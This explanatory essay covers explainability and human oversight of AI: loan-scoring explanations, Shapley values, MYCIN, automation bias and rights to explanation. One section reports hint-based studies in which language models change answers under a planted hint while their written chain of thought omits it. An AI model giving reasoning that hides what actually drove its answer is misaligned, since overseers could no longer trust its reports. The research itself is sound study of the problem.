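# What social scientists and ethicists have contributed to explainability and human oversight of AI systems

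## What explanation and human oversight mean for an AI system

An explanation of an AI system's output is information that lets a particular person understand why the system produced that output. Human oversight is the assigned task of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the risks of its use. Legislators and regulators increasingly require both when a computer's output affects important decisions about people, such as those on diagnoses, benefit claims, job applications and loans. The European Union does so in its data-protection law, the GDPR, and in its AI Act. Such rules seldom specify what an explanation must contain or what the person overseeing the system must be able to do.

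Suppose a woman applies to her bank for a loan. An AI system trained on the records of past borrowers estimates a 31% chance that she will default. The bank refuses anyone above 18%. A loan officer looks at the score and approves the refusal. The applicant is the affected person, the person someone makes a decision about with the help of an AI system. The officer is the overseer, the person whose job is to monitor the system and intervene. He is also the system's user, though in other settings the overseer and the user are often different people.

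### Two people who need an explanation

A loan applicant who has been turned down wants to know why the bank refused her and what she can do about it. If the bank refused her over a payment it wrongly believes she missed, she will want to contest the decision. If she did miss the payment, she will want to know how to get the loan next year.

The officer has to decide whether the system's estimate of 31% is right for this applicant. He needs to know what the system left out, and whether its training records included enough borrowers like her to make the estimate reliable. A letter that lists "recent missed payment" and "short time in current job" partly meets the applicant's needs, but it gives the officer almost no help because both facts were already in the file.

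Official definitions divide in much the same way. In *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) found no agreed definition of explainability among financial authorities. US agencies define it as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs", and one of them, which supervises national banks, asks how well bank personnel understand the system. The OECD wants the people affected by an outcome to get easy-to-understand information about how the system reached it. A bank could meet the American test even if an applicant didn't understand how the system reached its decision. According to international guidance for insurance supervisors, summarised in the same paper, auditors need more technical detail than policyholders do.

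### Why a learned model is hard to explain

Banks have long used credit scorecards, which add points for each year in a job, subtract points for each missed payment, and compare the total with a threshold. Anyone with the card can redo the sum. A scorecard is an inherently simple model, meaning that a person can follow its workings directly.

Training a large learned model adjusts thousands or even billions of internal numbers until the outputs fit the past cases. Nobody writes down the points for each input, and the effect of one input depends on many others. A missed payment might count heavily against someone who started work in March but hardly at all against someone with twenty years in the same job. The bank could print every number in the model and still not know why this applicant scored 31%. If it bought the system from an outside company, it may not be able to see the numbers.

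The usual way to explain a complex model's output is post hoc, meaning that a separate method accounts for the output afterwards without simplifying the model. The most common kind of post-hoc explanation is feature attribution, which gives each input a weight for its influence on the output. To explain an applicant's score, for example, the widely used method LIME makes small changes to the applicant's details, records how the score changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Another method uses Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members.

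A simplified version of the loan model shows how Shapley values work. Suppose the model's estimate for an average applicant is 12%, and this woman differs only in her missed payment and her short time in her job. The estimate is 20% with the missed payment alone, 15% with the short time in the job alone, and 31% with both. The missed payment therefore raises the estimate by 8 percentage points if it is added first (12 to 20) and by 16 if it is added second (15 to 31). Its Shapley value is the average over the two orders, 12 points. The short time in the job raises the estimate by 3 points if added first and 11 if added second, so its Shapley value is 7. The two values add up to 19 points, the difference between the woman's estimate and the average applicant's.

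Taken separately, the two facts account for 8 and 3 points of that total. The other 8 points appear only because she has both, and the method splits them equally between the two facts. The weights also depend on the starting point, and every one could change if the bank compared her with the average *successful* applicant instead. The textbook chapter *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring* says that most practitioners never specify this comparison group, and warns that attributions are not causal. A weight of 12 describes the model's arithmetic and is not evidence that the missed payment makes this woman more likely to default.

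Explanations therefore need faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what actually produced the output, not how convincing it sounds. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list inaccuracy, instability and misleading results among the known faults of current explanation methods. Neither the applicant nor the officer can tell that an explanation is unfaithful just by reading it.

A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ to change the output. Without the missed payment, the estimate would have been 15%, and the bank would have lent. A longer time in the job would have lowered it only to 20%, and the bank would still have refused. The applicant can use this information. The officer learns what separates approval from refusal, but not whether the model has classified this woman correctly.

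The bank could also go back to a scorecard. The insurance guidance suggests considering simpler models where the risks are high or the explanation tools have limitations. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more willing to accept a complex model if it predicts better and has adequate safeguards, while *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring* treats scorecards and related statistical models as the default.

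### When programs printed their own rules

Readable rules do not guarantee a good explanation, as the builders of expert systems learned in the 1970s and 1980s. An expert system is a program that applies if-then rules collected from human specialists. The best-known early example, MYCIN, advised physicians on infections and their drug treatment. Its explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by members of the project, one of them had added a command that displayed the rule in use as programming code. The team then saw that showing a physician the same rule in English would partly justify the program's questions.

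*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues (first published in 1977), describes the finished version. When MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY. The program then printed the rule that needed the answer. Under this rule, if the organism had three properties, all already on record, an infection caught outside hospital was strong evidence (0.8 on a scale up to 1) for a particular family of bacteria. The physician could type HOW to trace any of those properties back to an earlier rule or to something she had told the program. These explanations were faithful because their text came from the same rules that produced the advice.

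*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (William Clancey, 1983) describes how MYCIN's rules fell short as explanations when Clancey used them to teach medical students. One rule barred the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight, but the program had no record of the reason, which is that the drug builds up in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. The program also could not justify the order of its questions, which often depended only on the order in which someone had entered the rules. Clancey found that physicians who believed and followed such rules very often could not explain why the rules were correct. Similarly, a loan officer with a scorecard can see that a short time in a job loses an applicant forty points, but may have no idea why it should.

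### The forms of human oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes in its definition of oversight the requirement that someone assign it, so an employee who merely happens to be nearby when a system fails does not count. The assigned person's task varies considerably. The European Commission's 2019 *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* name three approaches, and their labels are still used.

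With a *human in the loop*, a person approves each decision before it takes effect, as the loan officer does. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The bank's system might send out refusals automatically while an employee monitors the daily refusal rate and halts the process if it jumps. A *human in command* decides whether, when and how to use the system. At the bank, this might be a committee that permits automated scores for car loans but forbids them for mortgages. Part of this work comes before the system runs. Guidance from the University of York describes it as judging whether a technology is safe, legal and well enough understood to deploy.

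These arrangements catch different faults. A loan officer reviewing one file cannot see that the system refuses applicants from one district twice as often as equally reliable borrowers from another, so somebody has to look at the refusals together. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports that participants in a 2025 research seminar made a similar distinction for software that matches people to jobs. They separated the risk of long-term discrimination, which arises across many matches, from the risk of a bad match for one person. At the same seminar, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg pointed to another kind of human involvement, a review that starts only when an affected person contests the result. Institutional oversight is broader than one person checking single outputs, because an organisation or the public reviews whether and how a system is used.

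### When a signature counts as oversight

The loan officer's signature on an automated decision may mean little. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, addresses this problem in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The EDPS reserves the word "effective" for human involvement that has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. If a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the EDPS argues, the decision is in effect automated. This tendency to accept a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing other information is called automation bias.

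The EDPS cites the police in Durham, England, as a classic case. From 2017, officers there used a program that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. They kept the final decision but frequently followed the rating. That doesn't by itself show that they had stopped thinking, because officers who checked each rating carefully and found most of them sound would also have followed the ratings frequently.

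An overseer should aim for appropriate reliance, which means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This is harder than it sounds. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, imagines a hospital system that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%. If the same figures held for the bank's system and its officer, each application were a plain yes or no, and the officer's mistakes were unrelated to the system's, the two would disagree about 26 applicants in every 100. The system would be right about 18 of them and the officer about 8. The officer would make the bank's decisions worse if he always backed his own judgement, and would contribute nothing if he always gave way. He can improve on the system only if he can tell the 8 cases from the 18, and the score by itself doesn't help him do that.

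The officer also has an incentive not to override the system. The EDPS notes that operators may avoid overriding a system for fear that its recommendation will later prove correct. If the officer approves the loan against the system's recommendation and the woman defaults, his override is on file, but if he refuses someone who would have repaid, the bank will probably never find out.

### Bainbridge's ironies

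Industrial psychologists studied the difficulty of overseeing automatic systems long before banks used machine learning models. In *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote about chemical plants and flight decks. She argued that designers who regard human operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators with the tasks the designers do not know how to automate. In practice, operators must watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong, and automation undermines their ability to do both.

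An operator who takes over from an automated system needs skills that fade without use. Controlling a plant takes more skill than usual when something has gone wrong, yet the operator on duty may not have controlled it by hand for months. He also lacks a current picture of the process, which operators who ran plants manually would build up by coming in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift. Monitoring is also difficult. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

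Bainbridge's most serious point is that a company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions. The operator cannot verify the calculations in real time, so he can judge only whether the results look acceptable. But if human judgement was inadequate to begin with, he has no good standard for "acceptable". Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". One of her remedies was to have the computer use methods and work at a pace that the operator could follow, even if that made it less efficient. The modern case for scorecards is similar.

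Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's studies of industrial control, and the analogy with a bank has limits. A loan officer does not have to watch a dial, and he can usually take an hour over a difficult file. The point about skill applies better. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the abilities of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Similarly, an officer who spent ten years assessing loans himself can check a score of 31% against his own judgement, but a successor who has only ever signed off scores may not be able to. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that the ironies Bainbridge described persisted in faster and more reliable technology, though it relied on published cases and could not establish how common they were.

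### Who studies these questions

A few social scientists worked on explanation early. Randy Teach, an educational psychologist, joined the MYCIN project in 1980. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts that he ran an experiment on how physicians explain their reasoning to one another, partly because he was struck by how little had been published on explanation.

Several disciplines now study explanation and oversight, and each would ask something different about the refused loan. Philosophers ask what makes an answer to "why?" an explanation, and whether the officer is responsible for a decision he could not check. Ethicists ask what the bank owes the applicant. Their question calls for normative analysis, which is argument about what ought to be done or what people are owed, rather than about what happens. Legal scholars ask what the applicant can demand and from whom. Psychologists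 test whether an explanation changes what she understands, or how often the officer catches a bad score. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, ask whether anyone could do the officer's job well with his screen, training and caseload. Sociologists observe what loan officers do when they receive a score.

The In-Mind article argues that computer scientists, lawyers and ethicists dominate debates on AI governance, and that psychologists and other human factors specialists are rarely an integral part of them. The article is arguing for a larger role for the kind of research its writers do.

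## How people explain things to each other: theory from philosophy and psychology

Tim Miller, then a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, similarly complained that AI researchers working on explanation relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. He argued that the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what a layperson will find useful. His review, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and became a journal article in 2019. It deals mainly with everyday explanations of single events, such as a refused loan, rather than the general laws that scientists look for.

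Miller drew four conclusions about how people explain things. People ask why one thing happened instead of another. They cite only a few of an event's many causes. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities. And what they say depends on what they think the listener already knows.

### Why this and not that

The philosopher Peter Lipton distinguished the fact, which is the event that happened, from the foil, which is the event the questioner had expected. Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well. Lipton's Difference Condition requires an explanation to cite something that caused the fact and had no counterpart in the case of the foil.

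The refused applicant could have several foils in mind. If she wants to know why the bank refused her rather than lending to her, the answer is the missed payment. Her short time in the job isn't part of the answer, because a longer one would not have changed the decision. If she wants to know why the bank refused her now when it lent to her four years ago, the answer may be that it has since lowered the highest risk it will accept. If she wants to know why it didn't charge her a higher rate instead, the answer is company policy, which no analysis of the model could reveal.

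Her Shapley values also rest on a contrast, but with the average applicant, whom she may never have wondered about.

Some experimental evidence supports Lipton. In a study by Chin-Parker and Cantelon that Miller reviews, some participants described robots and others explained why the robots belonged to a category. The explainers mentioned fewer features than the describers and picked out those that distinguished one category from another. However, the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber argue that not every "why?" question implies a foil. In their view, people sometimes ask because they are curious about how a fact fits into the world, and then they want an unbroken chain of causes.

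The harder problem for a designer is that people rarely state their foil. Miller suggests assuming that they are asking why the outcome differed from the normal case. That assumption would often work for the applicant, but less well for the loan officer, whose foil is probably the figure he would have guessed.

### A few causes out of many

Psychologists have studied how people choose among causes by giving them short stories. In one, by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, a Mr Jones dies when a teenager on drugs drives a truck into his car. Denis Hilton counted more than 20 events and 30 causes in the story. Some readers learned that Mr Jones had taken an unusual route home, others that he had left work early. When Kahneman and Tversky asked them to complete a sentence beginning "if only", readers tended to imagine a change to whichever event was unusual in their version. Readers who took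 the side of the teenager's family more often imagined the teenager acting differently.

Hilton and Ben Slugoski built a theory on this preference for the abnormal. People say that the space shuttle Challenger exploded because of faulty seals and don't mention the oxygen in the air, although the explosion needed both. Other experiments found that people also prefer to cite deliberate actions over accidents, and actions that break a rule. In a study by Samland and Waldmann, a professor and an assistant each took one of the last two pens from a cupboard, but only assistants were allowed to take them. Participants rated the professor's part in causing the shortage more than three times as strongly as the assistant's.

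A missed payment is unusual, within the applicant's control and a breach of an agreement, so people will readily accept it as *the* cause. If the bank had cut its limit from 35% to 18% the week before, that change would have made just as much difference to the decision, but people would still focus on the payment for the same reasons. Choosing causes this way is close to assigning blame, so a bank that explains its decisions the same way will tend to blame its customers.

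The psychologist Bertram Malle studied how people explain behaviour. They explain unintentional behaviour, such as tripping, by its causes. They usually explain intentional acts by giving reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires that led someone to act, but they may also cite the background to those reasons, such as personality, or whatever enabled the act to succeed. People also explain the behaviour of objects this way. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed a film of two triangles and a circle moving around to participants, who described the shapes as having intentions and emotions.

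Miller infers that people will expect explanations of AI systems in the same terms. In the loan case, those terms fit the bank better than the model. The bank wants to avoid losses and its managers believe that a 31% risk is too high, while the model has only computed a number. A letter stating that "our system believes you are unreliable" would sound natural but misdescribe the calculation.

### Causes, probabilities and the pregnant patient

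Miller makes two points under the heading "Probabilities probably don't matter", and the simpler is that a statistic alone rarely satisfies people who want an explanation. A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam will not be content to hear that most students got the same mark. Likewise, if the bank tells the applicant that 31% of borrowers like her default, she still does not know why they do.

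Miller also holds that people do not always think the likeliest explanation is the best one. In *Explainable AI* (2021), the slides for a talk, he illustrates this with a patient who has gained weight and feels tired and sick. Her doctor considers four possible causes:

| Cause | What it explains | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped exercising | Weight gain | 0.80 |
| Mononucleosis | Fatigue | 0.50 |
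| Stomach virus | Nausea | 0.50 |
| Pregnancy | All three | 0.15 |

If the first three causes are independent, the probability that she has all of them is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20. That is higher than the 0.15 for pregnancy, yet pregnancy seems the better explanation.

The patient comes from a 1993 experiment by Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall. Their participants did prefer pregnancy, but they had not seen these probabilities. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, points out that Read and Marcus-Newhall also collected participants' own estimates of how likely each cause was. In every story, multiplying those estimates made the three causes together less likely than the single one. People who chose pregnancy may have been choosing what they thought more probable, so the original experiment does not show, as Miller's figures suggest, that people prefer a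 simpler explanation even when it is less likely.

Lombrozo tested whether people prefer simple explanations even when they are less likely. She invented a planet of 750 aliens, one of whom had two symptoms. One disease caused both symptoms, and two other diseases caused one each. When she gave no figures, 96% of participants chose the single disease as the explanation. She then told 144 students how many aliens had each disease, varying the numbers between groups. When the single disease was two-thirds as likely as the pair, 61% still chose it. When it was one-tenth as likely, 39% did. As a group, the students behaved as if the simple explanation had been about four times as likely as the complex one before they saw the numbers.

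The preference is real but easily weakened. The students had to work out for themselves how many aliens would have both of the other diseases. When Lombrozo supplied that number (about 73, against 50 with the single disease), only 17% chose the simple explanation. People seem to use simplicity largely as a substitute for a probability they have not calculated.

In another version of her experiment, students saw the test results of 75 aliens one at a time and later estimated how common each disease was. When the odds were 1 to 2 against the single disease, it affected about 7% of the aliens. Students who had rejected it as the explanation estimated 8% on average, and those who had chosen it estimated 19%. This should worry anyone who relies on neat explanations. A loan officer who settles on "she misses payments", for example, might misremember his other files in the same way.

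The preference for simple explanations also depends on how the causes and effects are related. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found the preference strongest when either one cause or two could explain two separate effects, as in Cheryl's case. It was modest when two causes jointly produced a single effect, and under a third arrangement people preferred the more complex explanation. A score of 31% that depends on both a missed payment and a new job looks more like two causes jointly producing a single effect.

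### Explaining as conversation

Hilton (1991), in *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation*, combined contrast cases with the rules of conversation. In this model, a person first works out what caused an event, then explains it to someone else in a way that resolves the listener's puzzle. The second stage follows the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative talk. Speakers should say only what they believe and have evidence for, say as much as the listener needs and no more, stay relevant, and be clear.

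Slugoski and colleagues tested whether people follow Grice's rules. Participants read a police report about George, who had assaulted someone in a school fight, and then explained the assault to a partner. They talked about the circumstances of the fight if they thought the partner already knew about George's character, and about George if they thought the partner knew the circumstances. Grice's rules also show why an accurate list of facts from the file is a poor explanation for the loan officer.

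Irrelevant details also weaken an explanation. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student called David, who was said to study either 3 or 31 hours a week. Adding irrelevant details about David made the predictions less extreme in both cases. The effect vanished in a later study when the researchers said they had picked the details at random, which suggests that people had assumed anything they were told must matter. A bank that lists twenty factors in a refusal letter is likely to make the deciding factor seem less important.

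Miller concludes that explanation should be interactive, so that a person can ask a follow-up question or challenge the answer. Interaction was the least developed part of the research he surveyed. Some earlier programs were interactive, including Alison Cawsey's EDGE, which tracked what its user seemed to know, but Miller describes EDGE's evaluation as anecdotal.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

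People are poor judges of whether they have understood an explanation. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called one form of this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure, in which participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood how 48 items worked, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote out, step by step, how four of the items worked, answered a question that depended on the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items than before. They overestimated their understanding more for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities or procedures such as cooking pasta.

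One possible reason, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. A loan officer who has used a scoring system daily for three years could easily make that mistake.

The illusion of understanding also appears with explanations of AI. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues gave non-technical people a spreadsheet of Shapley-based explanations for single outputs and observed how they formed a picture of the whole model. Forty people took part in moderated sessions and 107 online. Participants felt they understood less after the researchers examined their understanding. A survey of user studies, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), reports work in which people consistently rated their understanding lower after being asked to apply it. It also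 cites a study in which inherently simple models improved people's performance on tests of understanding but did not significantly change how well they felt they understood.

*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) more directly separates people's feeling that they can predict a system from their ability to do so. Participants tried to predict how a system would classify the sentiment of sentences. When the researchers added noise to the system's estimates for individual words, people predicted its outputs significantly worse but rated it just as predictable as before. The paper's tentative explanation is that participants mistook their own opinion of each sentence for knowledge of the system. Loan officers, who also form their own opinions of applicants, could make the same mistake.

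Ratings of understanding are therefore weak evidence that people have understood. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested explanations that a language model wrote to accompany charts of another model's behaviour. Average perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96, and perceived trust also rose. Both ratings could have risen whether the text informed people or only reassured them. As a better check, the philosopher Douglas Walton proposed ending an explanation with an examination in which the listener answers new questions. The bank could ask the applicant what she thinks would happen if she reapplied after two more years in the same job.

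### Convincing or faithful?

If people favour simple causes that assign blame and cannot tell when they have understood, an explanation that suits their tastes could persuade them without accurately describing how the system reached its decision. Miller's review allows for this in a passage on building trust, where he writes that "it may be better to give a less likely explanation that is more convincing" if the aim is to get people to act in some positive way. He acknowledges that the explainer and the listener then have different goals. The bank wants the applicant to be satisfied, but she wants to know whether it treated her correctly. A letter about her missed payment would satisfy her even if the model had marked her down for her postcode.

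One reply within Miller's framework is that selecting among true causes is different from inventing false ones. He calls truth and likelihood important, Grice's rules forbid saying what one believes to be false, and Hilton treats truth as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. On this reading, the bank must establish what drove the score before deciding what to mention. That rules out the invented explanation but still allows a misleading choice. If the payment and the postcode were both needed to push the applicant over the limit, each made the difference, and the bank can mention just the one that embarrasses her without saying anything false.

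Disclosing everything would not solve the bank's problem either, because people cannot absorb it all. Todd Kulesza and colleagues varied how correct and how complete the explanations of a song recommender were. Explanations that were both correct and complete gave people the most accurate picture of the system, but required more effort. Complete but partly inaccurate explanations taught people more than accurate but incomplete ones did. They also reduced trust, so unfaithful explanations do not always gain people's trust.

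A deeper weakness of the reply is that it assumes the explainer knows the true causes. Miller wrote that a system explaining its own decision "is certain of the causes". That was true of MYCIN, which printed the rules it had used, but not of a large learned model with a separate explanation method attached.

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018) argues that most explanation methods fit a simplified model to the complex one, and that the result resembles a scientific model more than an everyday explanation. Newtonian physics, for example, is good enough for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Engineers know these limits, but an applicant who receives a feature attribution does not know where the approximation behind it stops working, and may take the attribution as a description of the whole system.

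They borrowed an example from Miller to show how a single weight can mislead. Someone believes a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If she is told it has three wings, she will assume it lost one and still think it is a bee, but if she is told it has two, she may decide it is a fly. No single weight for "number of wings" describes her reasoning. Similarly, a weight that correctly predicts the effect of two more months in a job may be badly wrong about five more years.

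Mittelstadt and colleagues saw a use for approximations, calling them a "do it yourself kit" with which a trained person who knows their limits can answer "what if?" questions. For everyone else they wanted, as Miller did, explanations that are contrastive, selective and interactive, and they added that these should help people contest decisions. A counterfactual explanation, which the same three researchers had already proposed computing, avoids some of the limits of approximations because it shows what the model itself does when an input is changed.

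### What language models write about their own reasoning

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, make it much easier to produce convincing explanations. Many of them write step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reads like a person thinking aloud, but it may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

Researchers often test this with hints, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes the procedure. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer. Then they ask again, adding a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C is a random option other than its first answer. If the model switches to C, they check whether its written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

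The results vary a great deal with the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a test by Cornish and Rogers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, on 445 logic puzzles. The model's text acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Another study it cites found reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but used only hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with its user. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports that the score also changes with the classifier used to judge whether a text has acknowledged the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) finds that the reasoning text and the final answer can differ in faithfulness, which matters to anyone who reads only the answer. A single percentage is therefore weak evidence of how faithful a model is.

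Some researchers think hint tests are too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, whose experiments used small models, argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Sydney Von Arx and Amy Deng argued in an August 2025 post for the evaluation group METR (cited in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*) that a chain of thought may be highly informative even when it is unfaithful. This is close to Miller's defence of selection, since any account short enough to read leaves something out.

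Lipton's rule limits that defence. In a hint test, the two versions of the question differ only in the hint. Some changes of answer may be due to chance, because these models can give different answers to the same question. In the other cases, the hint is the reason the model answered C rather than its original choice, B. Reasoning that omits the hint may be accurate about the chemistry or the arithmetic, but it does not explain why the model's answer changed.

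A more direct test is to tamper with the reasoning. *Lie to Me* reports that Lanham and colleagues cut a model's chain of thought short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it to see how much the answer depended on the text. If the answer stays the same whatever happens to the reasoning, it probably did not come from that reasoning. The bank can run a similar check on a refusal letter, whether a person or a model wrote it, by deleting the missed payment from the application and scoring the application again.

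## Ethical and legal arguments for explanation, and the counterfactual method

If the bank deleted the missed payment and scored the application again, it would learn what its refusal depended on. Whether it owes the applicant that information is a normative question. Some philosophers and lawyers think it does, but for different reasons, and those reasons call for different explanations.

### Informed self-advocacy

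*The right to explanation*, by the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, begins with Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which police arrest Josef K. without telling him the charge and the state executes him a year later. Because he never learns the rules, he can't follow them or show that he hasn't broken them. Vredenburgh's real-world example is Washington, D.C., which set out to improve its schools in 2009 and introduced a model to rate teachers, partly to help decide whom to dismiss. The model was complex and proprietary, and dismissed teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs.

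Vredenburgh says that people in this position lack informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their interests to decision-makers and to pursue those interests within an institution's rules. A loan applicant uses it when she pays off a credit card before applying because she knows the bank looks at debts, or when she gets a wrong entry in her file corrected. She would also use it if she had a say in the rules, such as by objecting to the use of postcodes. Being able to correct mistakes also matters for planning, because it makes little sense to spend four years working towards a mortgage if one false record could get the application rejected and nobody would fix it.

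Vredenburgh takes her account of rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. On this account, a right limits what decision-makers may do, and an important interest alone does not establish one. The limit must protect a weighty and widespread interest from a real threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose a burden small enough that nobody could reasonably reject it. She also confines her argument to hierarchical institutions, public or private, that people cannot realistically avoid. So a restaurant would not have to explain why it turned someone away, but a bank probably would have to explain why it refused a loan, because it is hard to buy a home without credit.

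Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* calls for causal explanations of decisions and also for normative ones, which give the reasons in favour of a rule. It proposes that experts provide explanations free of charge. The bank would therefore have to tell the applicant about her missed payment and also explain why one late payment should count for so much.

### Understanding, contesting and altering a decision

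Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, name three aims for explanations given to a person affected by a decision: to help them understand why the decision was made, contest it, and learn what to change to get a different result next time.

An explanation can meet one aim but not the others. If the bank refused the applicant because of her age, she may have grounds for complaint but nothing she can change.

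The paper appeared during a legal dispute. Earlier that year, Wachter, Mittelstadt and the philosopher Luciano Floridi had argued that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation, since the word "explanation" occurs only in its non-binding preamble. Other scholars thought the binding articles implied such a right. Wachter and colleagues kept to the narrow reading of the law but argued that organisations should explain their automated decisions anyway, including favourable decisions and those in which a person had taken part. They thought this was feasible because none of the three aims requires a description of the model's internal workings.

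Contesting a decision is probably the most demanding aim. A person who knows why the bank refused her may still be unable to prove that the refusal was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that explanations alone do not make decisions contestable, and that the GDPR may entitle people to further evidence.

### Rules that are clear but strange

Suppose the bank finds that people who apply after midnight default more often, and its model adds four points to their estimated risk. The bank can state this rule in one line, and an applicant who reads it will know how it affected her estimated risk but not whether it was fair.

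Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, separate two problems that people usually treat as one. A model is inscrutable if people cannot understand its rules even when they can inspect them. It is nonintuitive if people can understand the rules but cannot see why they should hold. The midnight rule is nonintuitive but not inscrutable. They argue that American credit law, the GDPR and the technical work on explanation all deal almost entirely with inscrutability.

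People tend to judge a disclosed rule by intuition. A missed payment sounds like a fair reason to refuse a loan, while a postcode sounds suspicious. Intuition works when a rule is obviously good or bad, but much of the value of machine learning lies in finding true patterns that nobody would have guessed, and intuition is little help in judging those. Selbst and Barocas would therefore examine how developers built the model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under, and require them to keep records of this.

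Such records would be more useful to a regulator or a court than to the applicant, and they can show that developers took care without showing that the rule is acceptable. The distinction also raises a problem for Vredenburgh's right to explanation. The bank's only reason for the midnight rule may be that it predicts defaults. Whether the bank has a normative explanation to give then depends on whether one thinks prediction is enough to justify the rule.

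### Objections to a right to explanation

Alex John London, a philosopher who writes on medical ethics, argued for accuracy over explanation in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and why lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. They used both because the drugs helped. London would treat an AI system the same way, by testing whether it is accurate and reliable for its task. He warned that insisting on a system people can understand could mean giving patients a worse one.

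Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, objected to the explanations themselves. A heat map laid over a chest X-ray can mark the area that most influenced a diagnosis of pneumonia, but not which feature of that area mattered. The doctor has to fill in the reason, and will naturally choose one that makes medical sense. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, quote the earlier paper's statement that this gap "relies on humans to decide what a given explanation might mean". Ghassemi and her colleagues recommended thorough validation instead.

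London's objection applies mainly to inherently simple models, which may give up some accuracy, while Ghassemi's applies to post-hoc explanations, which may mislead. In *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'* (2023), the legal scholars Babic and Cohen accept both points. They call post-hoc explanation "fool's gold" and would rather have legislators choose openly between a simple model and a more accurate one.

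The medical argument is weaker for loans. A drug trial follows the patients who did not get the drug as well as those who did, but a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can measure accuracy only for the people it accepted. Average accuracy also cannot show whether a particular applicant's file contains someone else's missed payment. And patients and doctors usually both want the right diagnosis, while an applicant and a bank may be in dispute. Such conflicts can arise in medicine too. If a hospital used a score to decide who got a scarce kidney, a patient who ranked low would have the same need to check and challenge it as a loan applicant.

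Scott Robbins, of Delft University of Technology, argues that an explanation is useful only if people already know which considerations are acceptable for the decision, and that if they know this, they could write the rules down and would not need machine learning. The second claim goes too far, because a bank can know that race is an unacceptable consideration without knowing how to combine forty acceptable ones into a good estimate of risk.

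Zerilli, Knott and colleagues raised another objection in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They argued that demanding the inner workings of a machine holds it to a higher standard than people, who are opaque too. A loan officer who refuses an application by his own judgement can say "she has missed payments", but he can't describe the process in his brain that led him there, and nobody asks him to.

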